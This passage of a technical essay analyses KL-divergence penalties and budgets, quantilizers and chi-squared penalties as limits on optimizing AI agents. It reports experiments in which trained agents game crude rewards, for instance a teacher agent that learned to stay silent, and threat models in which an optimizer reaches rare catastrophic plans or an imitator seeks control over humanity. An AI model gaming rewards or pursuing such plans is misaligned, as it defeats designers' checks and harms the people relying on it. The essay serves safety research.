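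The theorem addresses part of this question because it measures value using the optimizer's world model. If a new event makes the rewards unpredictable, V* falls, and a policy whose value is close to V* may be cautious or merely confused. The dangerous situations are those where the optimizer can predict the reward well but the imitator can't predict the demonstrator. The malaria example suggests that such situations exist, since the goal is clear and no person has a record of achieving it. People would also most like to use a capable agent in these situations.

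Uncertainty about new situations can also make an optimizer more careful. In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) study an agent that considers a large negative reward −L possible, although the true rewards all lie between 0 and 1. After a long run of high rewards, this agent becomes averse to novel schemes. For example, if it assigns a one-in-a-million probability to the hypothesis that an untried plan leads to a reward of −10,000,000, that hypothesis alone lowers the plan's expected reward by 10. Such an agent would have a reason to keep behaving as before when something new happens, but the theorem's optimizer does not, because its scores never go below zero and it has no special aversion to untried plans.

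The last premise is that we can learn about systems people can build by studying an uncomputable ideal. Cohen and colleagues call their reliance on Solomonoff induction the main limitation of their negative results. They defend Solomonoff induction as a formal model of extremely careful and open-minded reasoning, and argue that if such reasoning goes wrong here, we should be wary as machine learning becomes more careful and open-minded.

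The proof uses only one property of the imitator's hypotheses: for each hypothesis that fits the record, the collection also contains a twin that behaves the same way until some event E and differently afterward, with a weight that isn't drastically smaller. A small computable collection can have this property, as the two-hypothesis imitator did, and the argument would not apply to an uncomputable collection that lacked it. For any Bayesian imitator, a designer could therefore check whether the hypotheses include such twins and how much weight they get.

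The size of the bound does not carry over. K and d depend on the choice of programming language, and a language in which planning is awkward to express could make d very large. The results for computable approximations of the imitator hold in the limit of unbounded computing power, so they give no figure for a particular machine. The theorem also does not establish whether neural networks have enough of the relevant property, which is a question about training and evidence.

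### Whether simple optimal behavior makes plain imitation dangerous

If optimal behavior is so easy to describe, an imitator that prefers short programs might model people as perfect optimizers. Imitation would then be dangerous even without a reward-seeking agent. Krueger's *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019) raises a similar worry. A flexible model that learns to imitate human decisions, with a preference for simplicity, should recover something close to the process behind them, including planning, but it will not recover that process exactly. If the person plans only a limited number of steps ahead, for instance, the model might learn to plan without that limit. Krueger was quite uncertain how much the problem matters, and noted that such errors could turn out to be harmless or that designers could restrict the model to rule out planning.

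In a November 2025 paper in *AI Magazine*, Cohen and Hutter respond to this argument, one of six they address for why imitation could cause human extinction. They reconstruct it in four steps. First, "accomplish X optimally" is often a simpler idea than "accomplish X as a human would". Second, an imitator will at some point find that optimal pursuit of X is the simplest description of some of the human actions it has observed. Third, it will then pursue X optimally in similar contexts. Fourth, the optimal way to accomplish X typically involves gaining control over humanity so that nothing interferes.

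Cohen and Hutter accept the first step for the sake of argument and reject the middle two. No person has ever behaved optimally in the sense that the last step requires. Someone who agonizes for hours over the wording of a paper, or a company that makes ever smaller chips, is putting in great effort, but that is easy to distinguish from taking over the world to make certain of success. The data fit ordinary human competence and refute the dangerous idea that people act optimally in this sense.

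Even if the recorded actions happened to be optimal in a few contexts, the imitator would still have to account for the whole dataset. A model that acts like a human in most contexts and optimally in special ones is the kind the paper considers too cumbersome to be plausible. A dataset of only optimal actions would avoid that objection, but people can't generally recognize optimal actions, so it is unclear how anyone could assemble one.

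They also consider a messy learning system that settles on the wrong explanation because that explanation differs only slightly from the right one. They answer that training selects an explanation by its own fit to the data, so if a small edit would improve the fit, an advanced algorithm will probably make it. This is convincing where the two explanations' predictions differ for the recorded actions. A twin and its original make the same predictions for all of those actions, so no edit would improve the twin's fit, and only the difference in length counts against it.

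This reply does not undermine the KL argument. Theorem 1 relies on exactly the hypotheses that Cohen and Hutter call cumbersome, but it needs only a lower limit on the weight of the twins. In the worked total, that limit is 2^−1210. At that weight, an imitator sampling its own actions would never follow a twin in practice, but an optimizer can follow one with a KL divergence of 839 nats.

Trusting a plain imitator requires an upper limit on the weight of dangerous programs, which the theorem doesn't supply. The twins in the proof have a total weight of at least 2^−Δ, but the proof doesn't rule out shorter programs that fit the record and then turn dangerous. Christiano and Cohen disagreed about this point. Cohen and Hutter's reply to Krueger makes a large weight implausible, but only for models that treat people as optimizers. Their argument is about which explanations are natural and isn't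 backed by a theorem. The case for trusting a plain imitator depends on it more than the case against the KL penalty does.

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum also objected to the starting point of Cohen and Hutter's paper, that no human has ever gained total control over humanity. The commenter argued that people have lacked the ability to take control, so their failure to do so doesn't show whether they would if they could. Another replied that few people would want that much power, that people usually gain power gradually, and that a good imitator would share both traits. The first commenter thought the gradual pace also reflects what people are able to do.

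In Theorem 1's terms, the first moment a system could take control is an unprecedented event. The record contains no human in that position, so it can't establish what the demonstrators would do there. Cohen and Hutter also argue that very few people would accept human extinction even if they had total control. This argument depends less on the record, and it supports trusting well-chosen people with the decision.

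## A language model trained to play a teacher

Nobody can build the imitator in Theorem 1, so Cohen and colleagues also looked for the same kind of failure in a real language model. They used the base version of Mixtral-8x7B, which was trained only to predict text. They described it as nearly state of the art in 2024, but it is far weaker than the models of late 2026, and the agent they trained on top of it was weak too.

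### The conversation and the reward

In the experiment, the agent plays a teacher in a written conversation with a student, played by Mixtral. After each student reply, a small sentiment model, DistilBERT, scores the reply from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive), and the agent receives that score as its reward. The agent is trained to maximize the sum of these scores over the conversation, which ends when the transcript reaches 256 tokens.

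Mixtral is also the base policy, so the KL divergence compares the agent's lines with what Mixtral would have written if it had also played the teacher.

The agent is a single trainable layer on top of Mixtral. At each token, it receives the activations of Mixtral's last three hidden layers and the fraction of the episode remaining, and outputs adjustments to Mixtral's next-token probabilities. Cohen and colleagues trained it with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning method that chatbot developers commonly used at the time.

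### Why a fixed penalty was hard to tune

Cohen and colleagues turned to a KL budget after finding no constant penalty that worked. As an invented example of how this can happen, suppose one strategy adds 8 points of reward for 16 nats of divergence, and a friendlier opening remark adds half a point for 2 nats. The penalty must exceed 0.5 points per nat to outweigh the first strategy's reward, but any penalty above 0.25 already outweighs the reward from the friendlier remark.

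*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) found that training runs with the same penalty but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences. For some experiments, it adjusted the penalty during training to hold the divergence near a chosen target. But in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023), the reward under an adaptive penalty began to fall midway through training, because the policy had moved so far that the penalty outweighed the reward.

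Cohen and colleagues instead built the limit into the agent. Its layer has one output for each of the 32,000 tokens in the vocabulary and one extra output, which sets the fraction of the remaining KL budget that the agent may use on the next token. At the start of training this fraction is 1/16, so an agent with a budget of 20 nats may use up to 1.25 nats on its first token. Adding the other outputs to Mixtral's gives a new distribution over tokens. If its KL divergence from Mixtral's distribution exceeds the amount allowed for that token, the program blends the two distributions so that the divergence equals that amount. Otherwise, the agent uses the new distribution unchanged.

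After the agent draws a token, the program divides the token's probability under the agent by its probability under Mixtral and subtracts the log of that ratio from the budget. A token with a probability of 50 percent under the agent and 5 percent under Mixtral uses up ln 10, or about 2.3 nats. A token that is more likely under Mixtral than under the agent adds to the budget.

Cohen and colleagues trained three agents with a budget of 20 nats and four with a budget of 10. Each budget started at zero and rose gradually over the first 3 million steps of training. They discarded one of the 10-nat agents as insufficiently optimized because it collected much less reward than the others. Discarding it is reasonable for testing what a good optimizer can do within a budget, but it means the results don't show how often training succeeds.

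### What the agents learned

The agents with a KL budget of 20 nats learned to say nothing. They use much of that budget in the first few turns to leave the teacher's line empty, and the student responds with an empty line too. DistilBERT gives an empty reply a neutral score of 0.5. Once the transcript contains a few empty exchanges, Mixtral assigns high probability to more of them, so the agents can stay silent for the rest of the conversation while adding almost no further KL divergence.

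Silence raises the agent's total score because the agent receives a score for every reply and an empty exchange uses very few tokens. Suppose an empty exchange takes 10 tokens and a friendly one takes 40. Then 240 tokens can hold 24 empty exchanges, worth 12 points, or 6 friendly ones, worth at most 6 points even if the student is delighted every time. The 20-nat agents also learned to drop the blank lines between speakers, which makes room for still more replies. This change, too, added to the KL divergence basically only once.

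A KL budget of 10 nats is too small for the agent to change the spacing or guarantee that the student's replies will be empty. The agent still uses almost all of it trying to get both teacher and student to say nothing, and has moderate success.

Cohen and colleagues had GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI chatbot model, compare pairs of transcripts to check whether the teaching had become worse. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that the first-named policy won, with 95 percent confidence intervals.

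| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 20-nat agent against Mixtral | 11.3% ± 3.6 | 4.0% ± 2.2 |
| 10-nat agent against Mixtral | 15.3% ± 4.1 | 29.0% ± 5.1 |
| 20-nat agent against 10-nat agent | 17.7% ± 4.3 | 14.3% ± 4.0 |

So the larger budget produced a worse and simpler teacher. The interval widths match about 300 comparisons per pair. They reflect random variation in which transcripts were chosen, but not variation between training runs, and only three runs per budget were usable. GPT-3.5-turbo is also a dated judge, although a teacher who never speaks is easy to recognize as a poor one. Cohen and colleagues call the result bad but not catastrophic, and remark that the student would probably find the silence condescending.

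### Total and per-token divergence

Cohen and colleagues then retrained the agents on conversations of 512 tokens with the same total KL budgets. This halved the average divergence allowed per token, but it didn't make the conversations more like Mixtral's own writing. The proportion of empty teacher lines stayed about the same with a budget of 10 nats and rose with 20.

The result makes sense if most of the KL divergence comes when the agent first switches to silence. A longer conversation gives the agent more time to benefit from the switch, and a larger share of the transcript comes after it. KL budgets of 10 nats over 256 tokens and 20 nats over 512 tokens both average 0.039 nats per token, but only the 20-nat budget is large enough for the agent to make silence reliable.

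Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to think about total KL divergence rather than the average per token. The total is easy to compute. The sample code in Lambert's *Lecture 10*, part of an online course on language-model training, measures KL by adding up the log ratios over the whole response. However, few developers use the total as a limit. Lambert recounts that developers first steered training toward a target divergence, then went back to a small fixed penalty or, for many reasoning models, used none. He also describes a 2026 project to train agents that work in a computer terminal. A small KL penalty made collapses during training less severe but lowered the reward, and the project's final recipe left it out.

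*Ignore the KL Penalty!* (2025) varies the penalty from token to token according to how certain the original model is about the next token, so the trained model is penalized less for departing from the original where the original is unsure. On small addition tasks, this worked better than an equal penalty on every token. It is a sensible way to encourage exploration, but it would be backwards as a safety measure, because by Theorem 1 the danger arises in new situations where the imitator is unsure what the demonstrator would do.

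### Whether real teachers are ever this silent

The program measures the agent's divergence from Mixtral. The agent's divergence from the people who wrote Mixtral's training data is unknown, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it with a short calculation.

If a policy always does something that another policy does with probability p, its KL divergence from that policy is at least ln(1/p) nats, so staying within 10 nats requires p to be at least e⁻¹⁰, or about 1 in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even 1 in 22,000 conversations collected for training has a teacher who repeatedly gives no reply to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the agent is within 10 nats of the imitator but more than 10 nats from the demonstrator who produced the data, as the theory predicts can happen.

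The calculation is weaker than it looks because it assumes that the agent always behaves this way, and the 10-nat agents had only moderate success. If an agent shows the pattern in 90 percent of its conversations, the same reasoning requires human teachers to show it in fewer than about one in 96,000 conversations, or one in 1.9 billion if the agent shows it in half. The 20-nat agents are silent more reliably, but the threshold for them is about one in 485 million (e²⁰), and it's hard to be confident that a behavior is rarer than that in a huge collection of text.

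Mixtral wasn't trained on classroom recordings, and its training text may well include blank worksheets and unfinished templates where nothing follows a speaker's name. If so, Mixtral could be predicting its data quite accurately when it continues a series of empty lines. The agent would still be exploiting something that no trusted teacher does, but the error would lie in the choice of demonstrators rather than in the imitation. A comparison with a large set of real teacher-student transcripts would help settle this.

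### Repetition as a rival explanation

Cohen and colleagues attribute the small KL penalty for silence to its simplicity, since an imitator does not readily assign very low probability to simple behaviors. But silence is also repetitive, and language models are known to continue repetitions, which may also explain the small penalty.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, measured how repetition affects a model's predictions by copying a sentence many times into its context. After one earlier occurrence, more than 90 percent of the sentence's tokens became more probable, and their probabilities kept rising with further copies until they leveled off. *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023) found the same effect in every model it tested, including one with 30 billion parameters.

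Models also fall into loops without any reward for doing so. In *Repetitions are not all alike*, Mahaut and Franzon (2025) gave a model the openings of 16,000 ordinary sentences and had it always choose the most probable next token. It fell into repetition 82 percent of the time. In the teacher experiment, Cohen and colleagues sampled the student's tokens at a temperature of 0.05, which almost always selects the most probable token. So once the conversation goes silent, the student probably helps keep it silent.

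Speech models show a similar effect. In *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations*, Kim, Godiva and colleagues (2026) inserted the word "purple" into the recent output of two such models. The more often they inserted it, the more often the models said it over the next 20 seconds. These models also fall silent for long periods, which Kim and colleagues linked largely to a memory fault that discards the first entry in the model's stored context. Silence in a language system can therefore have causes unrelated to simplicity or reward.

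The repetition explanation overlaps with the Bayesian one, because a good predictor should also expect a long series of empty lines to continue. But if the KL penalty is small because the model tends to copy earlier text, it may be small only for behavior that repeats itself. That tendency would not reduce the penalty for a plan with 101 different steps, like the one in the chemical plant, and every step might add a substantial amount. The Bayesian account implies that any behavior with a short description adds little KL penalty once it is under way, whether or not it repeats.

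Two experiments could separate these explanations. Xu and colleagues developed a training method that makes a model assign a sentence lower probability each time it recurs. If Cohen and colleagues' agent used such a model as its base policy and silence still incurred little KL penalty, copying would be a poor explanation. The other experiment could reward behavior that is simple but varied, such as a teacher whose lines begin with successive letters of the alphabet.

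### The small agent and the crude reward

The agent's design may also have favored silence. A single layer can easily learn to make a line break more likely, while cheering up a particular student takes well-chosen words. The layer has about 393 million weights, but it can only combine features that Mixtral has already computed. A more capable agent might have found a subtler strategy, but the KL penalty for staying silent would be the same, because it depends on Mixtral's predictions and on how likely the agent makes each empty line.

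The reward is also easy to exploit. Rewarding every reply encourages the agent to produce as many replies as possible, which a designer could fix by scoring the conversation as a whole or by giving empty replies a score of zero. Sentiment rewards have also led to poor results in simpler settings. In *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (2022), a model with a sentiment reward and no KL limit produced stock praise such as "worth watching" regardless of context. Tighter KL targets kept that model closer to normal text, so the KL limit provided some protection in that case.

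The crude reward doesn't undermine the main finding. Developers add KL regularization because they expect the reward to have faults they haven't noticed, and here a KL divergence of 20 nats was enough for the agent to exploit one. But the experiment can't show how often a more carefully designed reward could be exploited with as little divergence.

### Which steps of the argument the experiment supports

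The experiment best supports the claim that an optimizer can make behavior that is unlikely under an imitator common within a modest KL budget. The agents did this, and the KL divergence was concentrated at the start, as in the proof of Theorem 1. The experiment gives weaker support to the claim that imitators assign too much probability to things their demonstrators would never do, because that support depends on the estimate of 1 in 22,000. The results fit the claim that imitators are especially unlikely to rule out simple behavior, but they also fit the repetition explanation.

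The claim that near-optimal policies are simple remains unverified, as Cohen and colleagues acknowledge. Silence is simple because doing nothing is easy to describe, whether or not it is optimal. If DistilBERT gave empty replies a score of zero, silence would be just as simple but would earn nothing. The experiment shows the result when a simple behavior happens to earn a high reward, but not whether high-reward behavior is generally simple.

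The experiment also didn't include an unprecedented event. The agents began changing the conversation immediately rather than imitating Mixtral until something new happened, so the waiting strategy remains untested.

### Related results from 2025 and 2026

As of late 2026, no one seems to have published a replication of the teacher experiment, and explicit KL budgets are still rare. *ARES* uses the budget interpretation described earlier to control how long a model reasons, which has little to do with preventing unsafe behavior.

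Training models to refuse harmful requests is a closer parallel. *Inference-time Alignment in Continuous Space* (2025) describes a common weakness called shallow alignment, in which most of the divergence from the original model falls on the first few tokens of the answer. As with the teacher's silence, even the original model tends to continue a refusal once the answer has begun with one, so switching to a refusal adds little KL divergence. Developers want these refusals, but the protection is weak because it depends mostly on how the answer begins.

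Training a language model does not always produce a large divergence at the start followed by almost none. *SAVeR²* (2026), which trains reasoning models to consider safety as they work through a request, measured the divergence at each token position. On safety-related requests it stayed high through both the reasoning and the final answer, while on general requests it stayed low throughout. The divergence is concentrated at the start when the original model is likely to continue the new behavior once it has begun, and developers can test for this by measuring the divergence token by token.

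## Limits of the penalty when the demonstrator is known exactly

In the plant and in the teacher experiment, the optimizer exploited the probability that an imitator gave to behavior its demonstrators would rarely or never show. If designers had the demonstrator's exact probabilities and used them as the base policy, plan x would be impossible, because the demonstrator gives it probability zero. But even trusted people very occasionally do some harmful things, by mistake or in a bad mood, and a KL budget gives little protection against a rare event that brings high reward.

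### How far a budget can raise a rare event

Let p be the probability that the demonstrator's actions bring about some bad event during an episode, and let P be the probability under the optimizer. To raise p to P with the least divergence, the optimizer acts with probability P as the demonstrator acts in the episodes where the event happens, and otherwise as the demonstrator acts in the rest. The divergence is

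P · ln(P/p) + (1 − P) · ln( (1 − P)/(1 − p) ).

No policy can reach P with less, because sorting outcomes into two groups never increases a KL divergence.

A simpler limit follows from an inequality that Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, use for a different purpose. For any function f of the agent's behavior, the optimizer's average of f is at most the KL divergence plus the log of the base policy's average of e^f. Let f be ln(1/p) when the event happens and zero otherwise. The base policy's average of e^f is then p · (1/p) + (1 − p), which is less than 2. So with a budget of b nats,

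P ≤ (b + ln 2) / ln(1/p).

When p is tiny and b is more than a few nats, P can reach roughly b divided by ln(1/p). The table gives the exact maximum for a budget of 10 nats.

| Probability under the demonstrator | Highest probability under the optimizer |
|---|---|
| e⁻¹⁰, about 1 in 22,000 | 100% |
| 1 in a million | 76% |
| e⁻²⁰, about 1 in 485 million | 53% |
| e⁻¹⁰⁰, about 4 in 10⁴⁴ | 10.3% |
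| e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ | 1.0% |

An event with probability e⁻¹⁰⁰ under the demonstrator would essentially never happen, yet the optimizer can cause it in one episode out of ten with a KL divergence from the demonstrator of about 10 nats. KL divergence averages the log probability ratio over the optimizer's episodes, and here that ratio is nearly 100 in a tenth of them and close to zero in the rest.

The same strategy works if the plant operator takes each step of plan x only by a random slip, with probability 1/1024. A KL budget of 10 nats lets the optimizer carry out all 101 steps in 1.4 percent of episodes, though it is far too small for the optimizer to do so in every episode.

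Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, searched for token strings that a reward model would score highly. Their best string had a probability of about e⁻¹³⁴⁰ under the chatbot Llama 2. A policy that wrote this string 1 percent of the time, and otherwise behaved like Llama 2, would have a KL divergence from Llama 2 of only 13.35 nats. In this case the optimizer would gain little from such a policy, since the average reward would rise by less than 0.03.

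A KL budget of 10 nats guarantees that the chance of a disaster stays below one in a million only if the demonstrator's own chance of causing it is below about e^(−10,000,000). No record of human behavior could establish that a probability is that small. Any finite budget rules out acts that the demonstrator has exactly zero probability of taking, but it gives only a weak guarantee against acts that are merely very unlikely.

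### Rewards with heavy-tailed errors

Making a rare event slightly more likely increases the penalized objective if the event brings an enormous proxy reward. Kwa and colleagues study when this happens by writing the proxy reward as true utility plus an error and examining how often the base policy produces extreme values.

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t eventually shrinks more slowly than every exponential e^(−at) with a > 0. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the base policy and has a finite mean, then for any target and any positive bound, some policy has an average proxy reward above the target and a KL divergence from the base policy below the bound. The result applies to both a perfect base policy and an imitation, because it uses only the distribution of rewards.

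Suppose the reward is always at least 1 and exceeds t with probability 1/t². Its average under the base policy is 2. Now raise the probability of exceeding t from 1/t² to c/t, for some constant c, without changing the relative probabilities above t or below it. Rewards above t average 2t in this distribution, so the change adds about (c/t) · 2t, or 2c, to the average reward. The KL divergence is about (c/t) · (ln(ct) − 1), which shrinks toward zero as t grows. With c = 100, the figures are:

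| Threshold t | Base chance of exceeding t | New chance | KL, nats | Added average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ | 1 in 100 | 0.13 | 200 |
| 1 million | 10⁻¹² | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0017 | 200 |
| 1 billion | 10⁻¹⁸ | 1 in 10 million | 0.0000024 | 200 |

The gain of 200 is arbitrary, and a larger c gives a larger gain. For any c, a high enough threshold makes the divergence as small as desired.

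With an exponential tail, by contrast, the optimizer can't get more reward for the same divergence by choosing rarer events. If the reward exceeds t with probability e^(−t), raising that probability to c/t produces a divergence of about (c/t) · t, or c nats, however large t is.

Kwa and colleagues show that high proxy reward comes from error rather than true utility when the utility is light-tailed and the error is heavy-tailed. The average of a light-tailed quantity can rise only slightly when the KL divergence is close to zero, so the average utility stays near the base policy's level while the proxy reward grows without limit. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. "Catastrophic" here means that optimization produces almost no gain in true utility, which is milder than the disasters in the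 plant example.

Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the error and the utility are both light-tailed and independent of each other, and utility has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty makes the true utility as large as desired. They examined the scores that two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, assigned to tens of thousands of token sequences. The scores mostly looked close to a normal distribution, which is light-tailed, but the larger model's scores on random tokens were ambiguous.

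A bounded reward can't be heavy-tailed, so the result doesn't apply to the scores between 0 and 1 in Cohen and colleagues' theorem or teacher experiment. Designers could therefore avoid this problem by bounding the reward, but Kwa and colleagues point out a drawback. A stock-trading agent's true objective includes rare, huge gains and losses. If its reward were clipped, the agent would have no incentive to limit the size of a loss beyond the clipping point.

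The theorem also doesn't imply that training will find the policies it describes. Kwa and colleagues think that, under an ordinary penalty, reward and divergence are more likely to both grow large. The result is best read as a limit on what a small KL divergence can guarantee by itself.

### Why true reward rises and then falls

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurements of a proxy reward going wrong. Human ratings are expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as a stand-in for human judgment. They had this "gold" model label 100,000 pairs of answers, and used the labels to train and test proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy and tracked the gold score as the KL divergence from the starting model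 grew.

They optimized in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Its KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n by their formula, or 5.9 nats for a thousand answers. Writing d for the square root of the divergence, the gold score followed these curves:

best-of-n: d · (α − β · d)

reinforcement learning: d · (α − β · ln d)

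The constants α and β depend on the method and the proxy. Both curves rise and then fall. If α were 1 and β were 0.25, for example, the best-of-n score would peak at 4 nats and return to its starting value at 16 nats. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from results with up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000 answers, which corresponds to 10 nats.

Cohen and colleagues attribute the fall partly to imitative base models giving simple behavior more probability than is warranted. Gao and colleagues themselves attribute it to the proxy failing on answers unlike those it learned from. For example, if longer answers were better throughout the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length even when more length no longer helps.

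The experiments favor the view that reward-model error explains when the decline begins. With the same language model, larger proxy reward models had a smaller β, so the decline was weaker. Increasing the language model from 1.2 billion to 6 billion parameters hardly changed the KL divergence at the peak or the gap between proxy and gold scores. A larger model is presumably a better imitator, so one would expect the peak to move if unwarranted probability in the base model controlled the decline. This evidence is limited because the comparison covers only two language model sizes.

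The two explanations are compatible, since reward-model error gives some bad answers high scores and the base model's probabilities determine how much divergence it takes to produce them. Best-of-n sampling multiplies the probability of any kind of answer by at most n. If half the answers chosen by best-of-1,000 sampling have some flaw, at least one in 2,000 of the base model's answers must have it. Checking whether people write such answers equally often would show how much of the problem comes from imitation. Gao and colleagues didn't make that comparison.

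Kwa and colleagues add that light-tailed, independent errors wouldn't cause a fall. But they think the features that earn undeserved reward also tend to make answers worse.

Gao and colleagues also tested the KL penalty. When the policy had moved a given distance from its starting point, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping training early. They warn that this result may depend on the training settings, and they used no penalty in their other reinforcement learning runs.

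Later work extended these curves. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods that train a language model directly on human preferences, with no separate reward model. Aouad and colleagues studied the effect of the amount of preference data, using a theoretical model in which rewards follow a normal distribution. In this model, the greatest possible gain in true reward is proportional to the square root of the smaller of two quantities, the KL budget and the log of the number of comparisons. They tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion and up to 300,000 comparisons. The formula explained 97 to 99 percent of the variation.

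Their result suggests letting the budget grow with the log of the amount of data. For 300,000 comparisons, this rule gives a budget of at most about 13 nats, and a thousand times more data would add only 7. However, the rule concerns average quality. A budget of 13 nats can raise the probability of a one-in-a-million event to about 95 percent, and a model with normally distributed rewards does not account for rare disasters.

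### Total variation and quantilizers

One response to these weaknesses is to replace KL divergence with total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to the same set of outcomes. Cohen and colleagues show in their Theorem 2 that total variation is a much worse safety measure than KL divergence. An optimizer that maximizes value under a limit on total variation makes only reward-optimal actions more likely than they are under the base policy.

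To see why, suppose the optimized policy made a suboptimal action more likely than the base policy does. Moving a little of that extra probability to an optimal action would raise the expected reward without increasing the distance from the base policy, so the optimized policy can't have been the best one.

The theorem holds even if the base policy is the demonstrator. If the limit is 0.1 and plan x has the highest reward, the optimizer can follow x almost 10 percent of the time even though the demonstrator never would, which would make the KL divergence infinite.

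A quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, limits probabilities more directly. It ranks the base policy's possible behaviors by proxy reward, keeps the highest-ranked ones until their total probability under the base policy is q, and samples from these in their original proportions. Each behavior it keeps becomes 1/q times as likely and the rest become impossible, so no event can become more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base policy.

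A quantilizer gives a far better guarantee for rare events than a KL budget does, because it limits the log ratio of its probabilities to the base policy's for every behavior, not just on average. A quantilizer with q = 1/1000 has a KL divergence of ln 1000, or 6.9 nats, from the base policy, and can raise the probability of an event from e⁻¹⁰⁰ to at most e⁻⁹³. An optimizer with a KL budget of 6.9 nats could raise the probability of the same event to 7 percent.

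The 1/q limit applies when the quantilizer ranks whole plans, but there may be far too many plans to compare. If it instead ranks actions separately at each step and keeps the best half every time, it can make a 100-step plan up to 2¹⁰⁰ times as likely.

A quantilizer also inherits any error in its base policy. In the alarm example, the Bayesian imitator gives plan x, which has the highest reward, a probability of 1/1024. With q at 1 percent, the quantilizer follows x about 10 percent of the time, while an optimizer with the same KL divergence, 4.6 nats, could follow it about 75 percent of the time. If q is lowered to 1/1024, the best fraction consists only of x, so the quantilizer always follows it. If the base policy were the demonstrator instead, the quantilizer would not follow x at any q.

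### Chi-squared penalties

The chi-squared divergence uses the ratio of probabilities itself instead of its log. In the definition that Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use, it is the optimizer's average of

optimizer's probability / base policy's probability − 1.

If the imitator gives plan x probability 1/1024 and the optimizer always follows it, the chi-squared divergence is 1,023, compared with a KL divergence of 6.93 nats. The difference is larger for rarer events. With a chi-squared limit of 1,000, an optimizer can raise an event's probability from e⁻¹⁰⁰ to at most about 6 in 10²¹.

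That strictness also affects harmless changes. Suppose a language model makes a small, independent change at each of 1,000 tokens, with a chi-squared divergence of 0.02 and a KL divergence of about 0.01 nats per token. The KL divergences add up to about 10 nats. The chi-squared divergence compounds to 1.02¹⁰⁰⁰ − 1, or about 400 million, because probability ratios multiply along a sequence. A chi-squared limit on whole sequences that stops dangerous plans could therefore also stop ordinary improvements in style.

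Laidlaw and colleagues avoid this compounding by comparing how often the two policies visit each state and take each action there, averaged over time. They do this because small differences in action can lead to very different situations. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gave slightly less insulin than the base policy pushed patients' glucose far outside the healthy range. But averaging also lowers the divergence for brief disasters. If plan x takes up the last 101 steps of a 1,000-step episode, its chi-squared divergence falls from 1,023 to about 103.

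They also derive a guarantee. Assume that the proxy and true rewards have a positive correlation r under the base policy. Then, with gains measured in standard deviations, the true gain is at least

(1/r) · ( proxy gain − √( (1 − r²) · chi-squared ) ).

If r is 0.8 and the chi-squared divergence is 4, the true reward is sure to improve when the proxy gain exceeds 1.2 standard deviations. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that a KL penalty on actions generally cannot provide a comparable guarantee.

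The correlation r is hard to estimate. If plan x has a very high proxy reward and destroys the plant, it may make the true r negative even though the imitator chooses it with a probability of only 1 in 1,024. A designer who estimated r from 300 sampled episodes would have about a 75 percent chance of never seeing x.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested both divergences in five environments. In the traffic simulation, for example, the proxy was average speed and the true goal was short commutes. Without regularization, the controlled cars blocked an on-ramp to keep the highway moving. The table shows the median true reward (higher is better) over five runs, using the best version and strength of each type of penalty.

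| Environment | No penalty | Base policy | Best KL | Best chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic, thousands | −57.4 | −2.28 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | −29.6 | −12.3 | −10.2 | −10.7 |
| Glucose control, thousands | −599 | −72.6 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Chatbot | 9.16 | 16.37 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Watering tomatoes in a grid world | 2.35 | 5.86 | 7.07 | 9.17 |

Chi-squared did best in four of the five, but the difference for the chatbot is smaller than the variation between the KL runs. Using either penalty mattered much more than choosing between them. The comparison also selects the best penalty strength by true reward, which designers can't observe in practice. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on this framework.

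*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) combines the KL and chi-squared divergences to train language models on preferences. Its chi-squared divergence is defined as half of Laidlaw and colleagues', so its value for always following x would be 511.5. If rewards range from 0 to R, the combined penalty lets training make a response at most roughly 1 + R/β times as likely as under the reference policy. For R = 1 and β = 0.1, this limit is about 11 times, compared with about 22,000 times under the KL penalty alone.

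Huang and colleagues compared their method with direct preference optimization (DPO), a standard method based on the KL penalty, by training a 1-billion-parameter model to write summaries. GPT-4o judged the summaries against a baseline. After one pass through the data with β at 0.05, the new method won 56.5 percent of comparisons and DPO won 55.8 percent. After four passes with β at 0.005, the new method won 51.6 percent and DPO won 0.5 percent. So the chi-squared term made training much less sensitive to a weak penalty, at least for the quality of short summaries.

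In the alarm example, a chi-squared penalty makes the imitator's error harder to exploit but does not correct it. Under Huang and colleagues' definition, with β at 0.1 and no KL term, an optimizer that gains one unit of reward from x follows x about 1.1 percent of the time, compared with 96 percent under the KL penalty. An optimizer that gains 103 units from x follows it every time.

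## Neural imitators and current language-model training

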